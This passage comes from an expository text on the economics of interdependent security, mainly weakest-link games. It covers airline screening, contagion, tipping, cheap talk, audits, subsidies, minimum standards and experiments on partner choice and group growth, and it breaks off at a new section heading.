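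Doubt about the other airline still discourages investment, but much less than under the weakest-link rule. When screening costs 185, an airline should screen if the other is at least 25% likely to do so. Under the weakest-link rule, a defender who pays 185 to prevent a loss of 200 needs to be at least 92.5% sure that the other will protect itself. The airline needs less assurance because screening removes the risk from its own bags whatever the other does. If screening costs less than 180, an airline should screen however unlikely the other is to do so.

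The effect of group size depends heavily on what spreads. A bomb can explode on only one plane, so adding airlines mostly divides the same risk among more of them. But a virus on one computer can infect all the others. If each unprotected computer independently infects any given machine with probability q, protecting one machine when nobody else does is worth only pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Members | Most an airline would pay if no other screens | Most a computer owner would pay if nobody else protects |
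|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

In both cases, a member who expects everyone else to protect would pay up to 200. A large network of computers that trust one another is therefore close to a weakest-link game, while a large group of airlines is not. Fire in an apartment building falls between the two. An insurance agent told Heal that a serious fire usually destroys one floor and damages the two above and the two below, so a resident of a tall building needs to worry about only some of the neighbours.

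### Tipping

When there is one equilibrium in which everyone protects and another in which no one does, getting a few defenders to protect may lead the rest to do so too. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) call this tipping in *Interdependent Security*, a later paper with the same main title, and give an example with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys their own plane and a 10% chance of passing one on to each of the other airlines. For airline 3, these chances are 20% and 30%. The loss is again 1,000.

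| | Airlines 1 and 2 (each) | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
| Most it would pay if no other airline screens | 63 | 162 |
| Expected cost if nobody screens | 433 | 352 |
| Expected cost if everybody screens | 85 | 200 |

At first, nobody screens. If a regulator requires airline 3 to screen, the most that airlines 1 and 2 would each pay for screening rises from 63 to 90, which is above their cost of 85, so both follow. Requiring airline 1 to screen instead would raise airline 2's limit only to 70, and nobody would follow. Airline 3 is the one to persuade because it passes on the most risk, even though its screening is the most expensive. The other two would gain enough to pay for it.

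Tipping is much harder under the strict weakest-link rule. If eight of ten defenders protect, each of the remaining two gains nothing by protecting unless the other does too. A defender has a sure reason to protect only when the other nine already do.

In larger groups, Heal and Kunreuther find that the smallest set of defenders who can tip the rest consists of those who impose the most risk on others. They also argue that this set is always the cheapest to persuade, but their proof shows only that the cheapest set has no unnecessary members. For example, if either one large airline that needs a subsidy of 68 or two smaller ones that need 14 each could tip everyone else, the two smaller airlines would be cheaper to persuade, at a total of 28.

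Tipping also depends on a plane being something that can be lost only once. If losses added up, screening would be worth pL whatever the other airlines did, so no airline's choice would affect another's.

### When protection also blocks the spread

The Israeli airline El Al screened transferred bags as well as its own. In the two-airline example, such screening is worth 200 to an airline if the other also screens, and 280 if it doesn't, because it then removes the risk from both its own bags and transferred ones. If screening costs 240, one airline screens and the other relies on it. Doubt about whether the other airline screens now raises investment, as it does with a fully effective vaccine, which is worth most to someone whose neighbours are unvaccinated.

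*Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) shows that different defenders also invest in the two kinds of protection. In its model, defenders know how many links they have, but not who their neighbours are or how many links those neighbours have. A defender with many links faces more risk from others, so protection is less valuable to them if it stops only direct attacks and more valuable if it also stops attacks that spread from neighbours.

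For example, suppose that p is still 0.2, L is still 1,000, and each unprotected neighbour has a 10% chance of passing on an attack. A defender with one unprotected neighbour would pay up to 180 for protection against direct attacks only, and a defender with ten would pay up to 70. For complete protection, the first would pay up to 280 and the second up to 721.

Well-connected people are the ones who get vaccinated, which is fortunate because they would otherwise spread the disease most widely. In airport security, the less connected airports invest rather than the hubs. Leduc and Momot group two-factor login with airport security, and standard antivirus software with vaccines, so which game computer owners are playing may depend on what they are buying.

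### When nobody knows how likely an attack is to spread

Defenders may also be unsure of p, the probability of a direct infection, and q, the probability of passing it on. *Uncertainty in Interdependent Security Games*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, adds this uncertainty to the computer-network model. Defenders there have no private information about costs or losses, and they all face the same known loss and share the same beliefs about the risks. They consider p equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, and q equally likely to be anything from zero to p.

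The only equilibria are still those in which everyone protects or no one does. The table compares the value of protection under uncertainty with its value if p and q were known to equal their averages. It uses the paper's example of seven defenders, with a maximum p of 0.9 and the loss rescaled to 100.

| Unprotected others | Value of protection, risks uncertain | Value of protection, risks known |
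|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 24.1 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 9.8 |

If protection costs 25, two defenders who stop protecting are enough to make everyone else stop, whereas it would take three if the risks were known. To tip an unprotected network into protecting, a planner has to make five defenders protect, compared with four if the risks were known.

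Uncertainty has two opposite effects on the value of protection. It lowers the value because attacks that get in easily also tend to spread easily in this model, so protection is most likely to fail when direct attacks are most common. It also raises the value, because q may turn out to be low enough for protection to be worth having, whereas at the average q a defender with six unprotected neighbours is very likely to catch an infection from one of them anyway. Both effects are small compared with the effect of the others' choices, which can reduce the value of protection from 45 to about 12.

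### When extra protection still helps a little

Under the weaker-link rule, which Richard Cornes studied in 1993, the lowest level of protection counts most but higher levels still help. One version replaces the minimum with the harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. If three defenders have protection levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the group's security is 0.36. Raising the lowest level by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the group's security, while raising the highest by 0.1 adds only 0.006.

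A defender who doubts its partner therefore has a reason to reduce its protection, but not to drop it entirely. When one of two defenders raises its protection slightly to reach 0.8, security rises by half that increase if the partner is also at 0.8, and by about a fifth of it if the partner is at 0.4. Under the strict minimum, security would rise by the full increase in the first case and not at all in the second.

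The drawback is that defenders free ride again. When n defenders are at the same level, an extra unit of protection from one of them raises the harmonic mean by only 1/n of a unit. With the earlier curved benefit, a = 100 and b = 20, protection settles at 0.8 with two defenders, 0.6 with four and zero with ten. Small errors selected the same levels in the weakest-link game.

Cornes and Hartley give an example in which members divide their income between private spending and the shared good, and each member's payoff is their private spending multiplied by the level of the shared good. If each income is 100, the best equilibrium under the strict minimum is for everyone to contribute 50. Under a weaker-link rule, there is only one equilibrium with any contributions, and as the rule gets closer to the minimum, those contributions approach 33 each with two members and 9 each with ten. If one member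 contributing nothing reduces the group's security to zero, as with the harmonic mean, everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium.

This rule describes efforts to keep out invasive species better than the minimum rule does. In Burnett's model, regions still invest too little, and better information about each other's costs improves the outcome.

### When the attacker chooses where to strike

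In the airline examples so far, the risk of attack has been fixed, but terrorists may avoid airlines that screen. Heal and Kunreuther show that such avoidance makes tipping easier, because each airline that starts screening leaves the others more exposed to attack.

Suppose that in the two-airline example, p rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for an airline that doesn't screen when the other does. Screening is then worth 300 to that airline instead of 200, and still 180 if the other doesn't screen. An airline's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do whenever screening costs between 180 and 300. At a cost of 250, both airlines do better if both screen than if neither does. At 290, both screening is still an equilibrium, even though each would expect to lose only 280 if neither screened. As with the burglar alarms, some of the spending only moves the attack elsewhere.

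*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) goes further by letting the attacker decide how much to spend and on which targets. In the weakest-link version, one defender protects n targets. If any of them falls, the defender loses a prize worth V and the attacker gains W. Each side chooses how much force to assign to each target, and the larger force wins that target, with ties going to the defender.

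Both sides need to be unpredictable. If the attacker knew the defence, it would either beat it by a small margin or stay away, in which case the defender would have overspent. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, because winning one is enough. The defender can respond by choosing one level of force at random and giving it to every target. The outcome depends on the defender's relative strength, r = V/(nW). The table shows the outcomes for V = 100 and W = 10.

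| Targets | r | Chance of an attack | Chance that every target is undefended | Chance that a target falls | Defender's average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 25 |

With five targets, the defence is strong enough that half the time the attacker doesn't attack. With twenty, the defender leaves every target undefended half the time, because it has to cover all of them while the attacker has to spend resources on attacking only one. Doubt about other defenders plays no part, because the model has only one defender.

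The model suits a pipeline or power grid with a single owner better than a group of independent firms. It also allows for spares. If each of the twenty targets had a duplicate, so that the attacker had to destroy both, the network would be only as exposed as one with ten single targets, and the defender would never leave every target undefended.

The prediction that the attacker strikes only one target depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson contrast this with a 2007 model by Clark and Konrad, in which extra force only raises the chance of winning and the attacker strikes every target.

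## Does sharing information about security levels help?

Defenders with private costs invest less because they can't tell who will match them. Carl could tell the other owners what a dike costs him, but they need a reason to believe him. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send and bind no one.

### Stating an exact cost

Barbieri and Malueg add a round of messages to their game. Each defender learns its own cost, the defenders exchange messages, and then they all choose their protection levels. If a message can state an exact cost, there is an equilibrium in which every defender reports its cost truthfully and then chooses the level that the highest-cost defender prefers. They do this without enforcement because that level is already the best equilibrium when costs are known.

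The gains can be large. In the earlier three-defender example, where nobody invested, whatever their cost, expected security rises from 0 to 0.4. In the group of five whose costs are either 20 or 60, nobody protected without messages. With messages, all five protect whenever they all report a cost of 20, which happens 24% of the time.

Defenders tell the truth about their costs because lying doesn't get them more security. Suppose defender A has a cost of 0.04 and prefers a security level of 0.96, while B has a cost of 0.25 and prefers 0.75. If A overstates its cost as 0.36, both build only to 0.64, and A gets less security than the 0.75 it would have had by telling the truth. If B understates its cost as 0.04, A builds to 0.96, but B still builds only to 0.75. B gets the same security as if it had told the truth, and A pays for 0.21 of useless protection.

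So overstating a cost hurts the liar, while understating it makes no difference to the liar. B therefore has no incentive to understate its cost, but no incentive to be honest rather than understate it either. The coordinator described earlier would punish B's lie by making B build to 0.96 as well. And if B benefited even a little from A's extra height, as under the weaker-link rule, B would be tempted to lie.

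The result also depends on defenders taking the messages into account. There is another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, so nobody has a reason to choose them carefully. Barbieri and Malueg assume that defenders do take the messages into account and then play the best equilibrium available. Even then, honesty removes only the loss caused by private information, because the highest-cost defender still sets the security level.

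### Saying only "favourable" or "unfavourable"

Defenders can't always share exact information. Two countries sharing intelligence about a common enemy, for example, may reveal only whether their situation is good or bad, to protect their sources. Barbieri and Malueg model this with two defenders. Each learns whether its cost will come from a favourable or an unfavourable distribution, tells the other which, and only then learns its actual cost.

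Honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose the favourable distribution is F(b) = √b and the unfavourable one makes every cost from 0 to 1 equally likely, as in the earlier example of a partner whose costs get worse. The table shows the average payoff of defender B, who has the unfavourable distribution, if A believes whatever B says.

| A's distribution | B admits to being unfavourable | B claims to be favourable |
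|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 0.056 |

A doesn't know B's exact cost after either message, so it chooses less protection in case B's cost is high. Hearing "favourable" makes A less cautious, and B wants A to choose more protection whatever B's own cost. Both kinds of defender therefore say "favourable", whether or not it is true, and A learns nothing. If defenders report exact costs instead, they gain nothing by lying. An honest defender's partner is already willing to match it up to its preferred level, unless the partner has a higher cost, in which case no lie would change the partner's choice.

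In the published version of their paper, Barbieri and Malueg warn that cheap talk may be useless if the language isn't rich enough. How rich it has to be depends on what is unknown. Two words were enough for the group of five because its members had only two possible costs.

Defenders may also have private information about how much protection is worth to everyone. Cox, De Geest and colleagues study such a game in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, though not under the weakest-link rule. Each player has some evidence about the return on contributions and can gain by exaggerating that return to get the others to give more. A larger group has more people to persuade, but any one message is less likely to change their decisions. The temptation to exaggerate therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with group size.

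### Announcing what you will do

Players can also send messages about their plans. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, used the Texas payoffs, with known costs, in an experiment at the University of Pittsburgh. Twelve groups of nine played eight rounds each. In eight of the groups, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. After each round, players learned the group's lowest effort but not who had chosen what.

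By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without. With so few groups, the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.06), but the collapse without messages matches many earlier experiments.

Counting majorities can overstate success in a weakest-link game, so earnings are a better measure. A player could earn at most $10.40 over the eight rounds, and would earn $5.60 if everyone in the group chose 1 throughout. Players in the four groups without messages averaged between $4.23 and $4.90, so they would have earned more if everyone had always chosen 1. Six of the eight groups with messages averaged between $7.26 and $10.40. The other two averaged $3.90 and $4.72, no better than the groups without messages.

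About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. But in three of the four groups without messages, one player started at 1, and the rest quickly followed. In groups with messages, players could announce another attempt, and Blume and Ortmann think that players used the messages partly to negotiate in this way.

A promise to choose 7 is self-committing, because a player who expects the others to believe it, and so to choose 7, does best to keep it. But it isn't self-signalling, because a player can want the others to believe it even when it is false. A player who plans to choose 4 still wants everyone else to choose 7, since this removes the risk that someone goes below 4. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection to cheap talk, and it applies equally to the defender who understates its cost.

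Most players were honest anyway. In the first round, 86% of those who announced 7 then chose it. But if eight others each independently have an 86% chance of keeping that promise, all of them keep it only 30% of the time. If anyone who breaks the promise chooses 1, then 7 is worth choosing over 1 in a single round only if the chance that all eight keep it is at least 50%. Unanimous promises may well be more reliable than this, because some players probably broke their promise after seeing low numbers from others. A player with seven rounds to come also has more reason to risk choosing 7.

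In the two groups that failed to converge on 7, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. Others announced 1 and chose it. Blume and Ortmann suggest that these players didn't want to mislead the others into wasting effort.

Evidence from games played only once is less encouraging for large groups. Feltovich and Grossman (2015), in *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?*, had groups of 2 to 15 play a threshold game. Each member chose a suggestion, such as "Everyone should choose X", and the group saw either one suggestion, picked at random, or all of them. Suggestions helped in both cases, but the benefit fell sharply as groups grew.

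This fits the Pittsburgh results, where messages had no clear effect in the first round. It fits less well with the Vienna experiment, where groups of ten that knew the threshold succeeded three times as often with pledges, though those players had an obvious number to pledge.

Players may not even need to send the message. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016) reports experiments with stag-hunt games, in which players choose between a safe option and a joint project that pays more if the others join too. It finds that even a small charge makes players send far fewer messages, yet they can reach the best outcome about as often as when messages are free. One explanation is forward induction, or working out a player's plans from the options that player has passed up. A player who could have paid to reassure the others but didn't presumably expected the joint project to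 succeed anyway.

### Seeing every choice or only the lowest

After a bad round, a defender who sees only the group's lowest level of protection can't tell whether one member failed to protect or nearly all did. *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested how much this matters. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played in fixed groups of four for thirty rounds, choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Some groups saw all four choices after each round, and others saw only the lowest.

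Each unit of effort cost a player 5. In one version, every player earned 6 for each unit of the group's lowest effort during the first ten rounds, so a player needed to be 94% sure that each of the others would raise their effort before it was worth doing the same. Effort was low in both kinds of group. The payment then rose to 10, which lowered the required confidence to 79%.

At first, the lowest effort rose by similar amounts in groups that saw only the minimum and groups that saw every choice. It then levelled off in the first kind of group but kept rising in the second. The cost of effort times the number of players was still twice the benefit, so the theories of small errors would have predicted a return to the lowest possible effort.

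The difference came from players who had gone above the minimum. They tended to cut back in the next round under both kinds of feedback, but the average cut was 75% larger when they saw only the minimum. Players at the minimum behaved much the same either way. A player who can see that two of the others have also moved up may wait for the last one, but might give up after seeing only another minimum of zero.

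Full feedback also helped groups that started with the higher payment. It gave them no added protection against a later cut in the payment, because effort held up under both kinds of feedback. Brandts and Cooper conclude that managers should publicise even failed attempts to improve, so that those who tried know they weren't alone.

Sharing information may not help if each defender sees only some of the others' security levels. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2011), almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when every player could watch everyone else's choices in real time. When players sat in a circle and saw only their immediate neighbours' choices, they did no better than groups without real-time information. A player who sees a neighbour's high effort learns little about the players further round the circle, and a neighbour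 who cuts back may be reacting to someone out of sight. A firm that can inspect its own suppliers, but not their suppliers, is in a similar position.

### Verified grades

An audit or a security rating gives others reason to believe a defender is well protected, because the defender can't simply claim a good result. But this doesn't guarantee more protection, because all the defenders react to what they learn. This differs from the case of a lone expert among naive defenders, who can't lose by learning more.

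This example uses the same two defenders and benefit curve as before. The defenders' costs are equally likely to come from the favourable or the unfavourable distribution, and an auditor checks which it is and publishes the grade. The table gives expected security in the best equilibrium.

| Pair | How common | Nothing published | Verified grades | Exact costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 1/4 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
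| One of each | 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Both unfavourable | 1/4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

If the defenders graded themselves, both would claim to be favourable and the result would be the "nothing published" column. Verified grades change what happens to each pair, but the average stays exactly the same, and so does the average payoff. The favourable pairs gain nearly as much as the unfavourable ones lose, and small gains for the mixed pairs make up the difference. (The exact balance comes from this benefit curve, and with other curves the average could change.)

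As before, bad news about one defender leads both to build less, because each thinks the other is less likely to match its protection. Two unfavourable defenders build no protection, whereas without grades each would have built some because it would have seen an even chance that the other was favourable.

Sharing exact costs works much better than sharing grades, even for two unfavourable defenders, because each then knows exactly how much protection the other is willing to provide. A two-class rating may therefore discourage a weak firm's partners without revealing what level of protection the firm could still match.

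Making verified disclosure voluntary might not change much. A defender with a favourable grade gains by publishing it, so others should take silence as a sign of an unfavourable grade. But people don't always draw this conclusion. Ertaç, Gümren and Koçkesen (2017), in *Strategic Feedback in Teams*, cite an experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which players were less suspicious of silence than they should have been. A weak defender could therefore partly conceal its weakness by staying silent.

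### When feedback discourages the weakest member

In their own experiment, with 165 participants at Koç University in Istanbul, Ertaç and colleagues found a different way disclosure can do harm. Each team had two members and a manager. The computer gave each member high or low ability with equal probability, and only the manager saw the result. The manager could reveal both abilities or say nothing, but couldn't lie. In a separate set of rounds, the manager couldn't give feedback.

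Each unit of effort produced 10 units of output for a high-ability member and 5 for a low-ability one. The manager's pay depended on the lower of the two members' outputs, but each member earned more from effort if their own ability was high and less if their partner's was, as might happen if the two were competing for a promotion.

A member who knows nothing about either member's ability does best to choose an effort of 8. A low-ability member who learns that their partner has high ability cuts their effort to 2, and the team's output falls from 40 to 10. The partner raises their effort to 14, but the extra work does not increase the team's output.

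| Team | Predicted, abilities unknown | Predicted, abilities known | Measured, no feedback | Measured, public feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 80 | 100 | 65 | 93 |
| One high, one low | 40 | 10 | 42 | 23 |
| Both low | 40 | 30 | 33 | 26 |
| All teams | 50 | 37.5 | 44 | 40 |

Feedback helped teams with two high-ability members and hurt the rest. Across all teams, the small difference between no feedback and public feedback could easily be due to chance. Private feedback, where the manager could inform only one of the two members, did slightly worse, with an average of 36, and the evidence that it did harm was somewhat stronger.

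The experiment is only a partial guide to security. Team members lost nothing when the team's minimum was low, and they worked less when their partner was capable, but in a weakest-link security game a capable partner is a reason to protect more. Ertaç and colleagues note that if effort rose with the partner's ability, there would be an equilibrium in which the manager reveals everything. The experiment's result applies best to a firm whose security depends on its weakest department but which pays its departments to outdo one another.

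In theory, a manager who has to tell both members the same thing should speak only when both have high ability. Silence is then mildly bad news, but it lowers the other teams' predicted output only from 40 to about 37. The managers in the experiment revealed the abilities of mixed teams 42% of the time, even though doing so reduced their own pay.

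## What else raises the lowest level of protection?

Better information can bring a group closer to the level of protection that the member with the highest costs will accept, but it can't raise that level. If Carl's stretch of coast is very expensive to build on, Andy may do better to pay for some of Carl's dike.

### Paying for another defender's protection

Defenders A and B again have pL = 100 and the curve S(e) = 2e − e². Protection costs A 20 per unit and B 200, so neither builds and each expects to lose 100. If A can send its own engineers to do B's work for 20 per unit, A pays 40 for each unit of shared protection and raises the level to 0.8. This costs A 32, and it expects to lose another 4 to attacks that still get through, so A is better off by 64. B pays nothing and gains 96. A would give some help as long as each unit of B's protection cost A less than 180.

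The economist Simon Vicary pointed out in 1990 that such gifts can be purely selfish. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote his remark that the gifts "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

Help in kind is less attractive if B would have done some of the work anyway. At a unit cost of 80, B builds to 0.6 on its own. If A's engineers do some of that work first, B does that much less. To reach 0.8, A would therefore have to pay for B's whole dike, at a total cost of 36. It can have 0.6 for 28, so it gives nothing.

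A gift of money fails here for another reason. It doesn't change what B's next unit of dike costs or saves, so B keeps the money and still stops at 0.6. A would have to make the payment conditional on B building higher. On the earlier figures, both would gain if A paid B 4 to go from 0.6 to 0.75, provided B couldn't take the 4 and still stop at 0.6.

### Money or help in kind

Unconditional money can work if the recipient spends more on protection as it gets richer. Lei and colleagues tested a version of this case in which two countries each want to spend two thirds of their wealth on the shared good. If the poorer one receives 3, it spends 2 of that on the good, and the donor has to spend 2 more at home to match it. The donor pays 5 in total to raise the shared level by 2. This is worthwhile only if the poorer country has less than 40% of their combined wealth, and the donor then gives just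 enough to bring it up to 40%.

Help in kind has the same result as long as the recipient still pays for part of its own contribution, because the recipient can then spend that money elsewhere. But if the poorer country has less than about 14% of the wealth, the donor does best by paying for both countries' contributions, which leaves the recipient no spending to cut. According to Lei and colleagues, a 2002 paper by Vicary and Todd Sandler found that giving money can be better for both countries when they are equally efficient at producing the good.

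Lei and colleagues had 140 students in New Zealand play in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each pair had ten units of wealth, divided unequally between the two players. In each round, players could first give some of their wealth to each other and then contribute to the shared good. The table shows the lower of the two contributions, and the measured values are averages over the last twenty rounds.

| Wealth of the two players | Best equilibrium without gifts | Predicted with gifts | Measured, money | Measured, in kind |
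|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2 | 3 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 1 | 3 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

In the very unequal pairs, the richer player gained from giving. Richer players averaged 25.7 per round when gifts were in kind and 23.8 when they were money, compared with at most 19 in the best equilibrium without gifts. Gifts of money helped the giver less because recipients spent some of the money on themselves.

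In the mildly unequal pairs, money did better, mainly because help in kind led to mismatched contributions more often. But the richer players averaged only 23.5 with money and 22.1 with help in kind, less than the 25 they would have earned if nobody had given anything and both players had contributed 2. The figure of 25 assumes perfect coordination, which is optimistic, but the comparison suggests that a small gap in wealth may not be worth closing with gifts.

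When the richer players could choose between giving money and giving in kind, they mostly gave in kind, even in the mildly unequal pairs (212 of 279 gifts), where money worked better. Lei and colleagues suggest that the richer players wanted control over how the recipient used the gift. The differences between money and help in kind are fairly small, and each version had only 10 to 18 pairs, so it is less certain which form works better than it is that helping a very poor partner works.

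### When cheaper technology changes nothing

Lowering the weakest defender's costs helps only until someone else becomes the weakest. If three defenders prefer levels of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9, helping only the first cannot raise the best equilibrium above 0.6.

When costs are private, even that first gain may not occur. Barbieri and Malueg recommend technology transfer, but warn that it can be futile if the cost distribution isn't regular in the sense defined earlier.

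Suppose three defenders have costs equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the benefit curve from the earlier private-cost examples. Nobody invests. If a donor gives one of them technology that makes protection free, the other two still doubt each other and invest nothing, as in the earlier two-defender example, so security stays at zero. If the donor also gives the technology to a second defender, the third can be sure that both others will match it, so it builds to its preferred level and expected security rises from 0 to 0.5.

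### Minimum standards

A binding minimum standard, or floor, forbids every level below it. Suppose A's unit cost is still 20 but B's is 150, so B's preferred level is 0.25. The table shows which shared levels remain equilibria under different floors, and the payoffs at the highest of those levels.

| Floor | Equilibrium levels | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.25 | −61.25 | −93.75 | −155 |
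| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | −61.25 | −93.75 | −155 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −35 | −100 | −135 |
| 0.575 | 0.575 | −29.6 | −104.3 | −133.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −19 | −136 | −155 |

The floor of 0.2 removes only outcomes that are worse for both defenders. Both should welcome it, since it guarantees each that the other will build too. Any floor above 0.25 makes B worse off than in the best equilibrium without a floor. At 0.5, B does no better than if nobody had any protection, and above that it does worse. The pair's total is highest at 0.575, so the best floor for the pair is too high for B. At 0.9, the pair's total is no better than in the best equilibrium without a floor.

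A floor above B's preferred level also needs enforcement. With a floor of 0.5, B gains 6.25 by secretly dropping to 0.25. A fine slightly above that is enough if the regulator always catches B, but if it catches B only one time in five, the fine has to exceed 31.25. A regulator that doesn't know B's costs can't tell which floors are too high.

A required minimum gives defenders no reason to exceed it. In a large group of identical defenders, the theories of small errors predict that protection will fall to that minimum instead of to zero, so the regulator in effect chooses the group's level of security.

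If defenders can buy self-insurance, a floor can also be too low. In the earlier example with pL = 10, b = 2 and d = 4, everyone may self-insure at a cost of 4 each. A floor of 0.5 forces each defender to spend 1 on protection, but half of all attacks still get through, for an expected loss of 5. Self-insurance is still worth buying at 4, so the defenders may now pay 5 each for both. For a group that stays at the floor, self-insurance costs more than it saves only if the floor is above 0.6.

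According to Brooks, a common standard can also backfire when one owner on the island is very worried about the sea and the other hardly cares. A single outer dike of uniform height can then be worse for the pair than letting the worried owner wall off their own land.

### Agreements between unequal defenders

States have no regulator above them, so they have to agree on a standard themselves. Caparrós and Finus (2020) study such agreements in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*.

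If the members are identical, an agreement only has to specify the best equilibrium, because each member will want to keep to it if the others do. A clause that brings the agreement into force only once everyone has signed also removes the risk of being the only one to build, because no signer has to build if somebody else refuses to sign.

Members with unequal costs must also agree on compensation. In the example with unit costs of 20 and 150, raising the lowest level of protection from 0.25 to 0.575 raises A's payoff by 31.7 and lowers B's by 10.6. B won't sign unless A pays it at least 10.6, and A benefits as long as it pays less than 31.7. If a second country has the same costs as A, it also gains 31.7. Either country would be willing to compensate B alone, but each would prefer that the other did. The weakest-link rule had removed free riding from the building of dikes, but it returns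 when the countries decide who compensates B.

### Choosing partners

In the Texas experiment, players with a low-effort member in their group could only accept the low effort or cut their own. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, used the same payoffs but let students at Maastricht University also choose which members of their group to deal with in each of 30 rounds. Two players dealt with each other only if both agreed. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among that player and their partners, and it shrank in proportion to the number of group members they didn't deal with. Everyone could see everyone else's past choices.

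| Group | Average effort | Average of the groups' lowest efforts | Group's average earnings per round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 members, fixed | 4.00 | 2.93 | 630 |
| 8 members, choosing partners | 6.85 | 6.27 | 913 |
| 24 members, fixed | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1,493 |
| 24 members, choosing partners | 6.83 | 5.41 | 2,444 |

Each kind had only three groups of 24, but every group that could choose partners did far better than any group that couldn't. The theory that Riedl and colleagues used as a benchmark had predicted the lowest effort in all four cases.

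Excluding someone can immediately raise a player's earnings. In a group of eight, a player who chooses effort 7 and has one partner at effort 1 earns 10 points. Without that partner, and with everyone else at 7, the player earns 111. When a partner's effort was the lowest among a player's partners and lower than the player's own, the player excluded that partner 38.5% of the time. Players excluded partners who had matched or exceeded their own effort only 0.6% of the time. About half of all exclusions reduced the excluder's earnings in the short run, so many players were probably thinking about later rounds.

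Most excluded players soon returned. In 72% of cases, an excluded player who had made the lowest effort raised it the next time. In nine of the ten groups of eight, every player was choosing an effort of 7 within ten rounds, and by then nearly all groups had stopped excluding anyone.

Choosing partners may help partly because exclusion makes low effort risky. In a fixed group, a player who chooses 1 always earns 70 points, but a player with no partners earns nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published version of the study, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that choosing partners also helped when exclusion did not materially affect the person excluded.

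One player in a group of 24 kept returning to lower effort, and some of the others eventually excluded that player permanently. In an average round, only 5 of the other 23 were willing to interact with this player. With five partners, even full effort earns 28 points, less than half of what each player earns in the worst equilibrium of a fixed group.

All players in this experiment had the same costs, so any of them could afford to win back their partners. A defender with very high costs might not be able to, and excluding that defender would then protect the others but leave the excluded defender with nothing.

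Exclusion also has to stop the harm. In the experiment, a low-effort player couldn't hurt anyone through a shared partner, but an intruder on a network may be able to move from one partner to the next. Riedl and colleagues consider a similar objection, that disease can enter a country by an indirect route, and think such spread is unlikely if well-protected countries deal only with one another. That is reasonable if everyone cuts the same links, but a single partner who keeps dealing with the excluded defender can leave the others exposed.

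*Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020) reports that the freedom to change partners helped high-effort players find one another, but in star-shaped networks it made the central player less able to coordinate the others.

### Growing slowly

A group can also build its membership gradually. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a game where larger groups had an advantage. Large groups with high effort emerged in most of the communities they studied. These groups seem to have grown from small ones whose members always made the maximum effort and trusted one another not to overreact when effort occasionally dipped.

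Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, directly tested the effect of group growth. In the growing groups, two students began playing a version of the Texas game, and after five or six rounds others started to join, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. Everyone knew the schedule. In nine of these groups, newcomers saw the lowest effort from every earlier round, and everybody knew that they had seen it. In three others, newcomers learned nothing about earlier rounds. Five further groups had twelve members from the start.

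| Group | Lowest effort in the fourth round with twelve members |
|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers informed | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grown, newcomers not informed | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine informed groups kept their lowest effort at 7 as they grew to twelve members. When each group counts as one observation, the evidence that informed groups did better than groups that started large is only suggestive (p just under 0.1). But none of the earlier experiments that Weber reviews had produced a group of that size in which everyone chose 7.

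At these payoffs, a player in a pair needs to be only 50% sure of the other to choose 7 over 1, but a player among twelve needs to be 94% sure of each of the others. A group that starts small and grows can establish a record of high effort while the required confidence is low. Newcomers can rely on that record only if they are informed of it, and the older members know this.

Growth is still risky. Of the 34 times a growing group's lowest effort fell, 24 came when someone joined. In one group, the players came to expect the lowest effort to drop by one with each newcomer, and several lowered their choices in advance. In a later experiment by Weber, four participants acted as managers and decided how fast to add members. All four went too fast at first and saw effort fall. Two then started again more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. As Weber notes, these results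 don't show how a group that is already large can recover.

### Raising the reward

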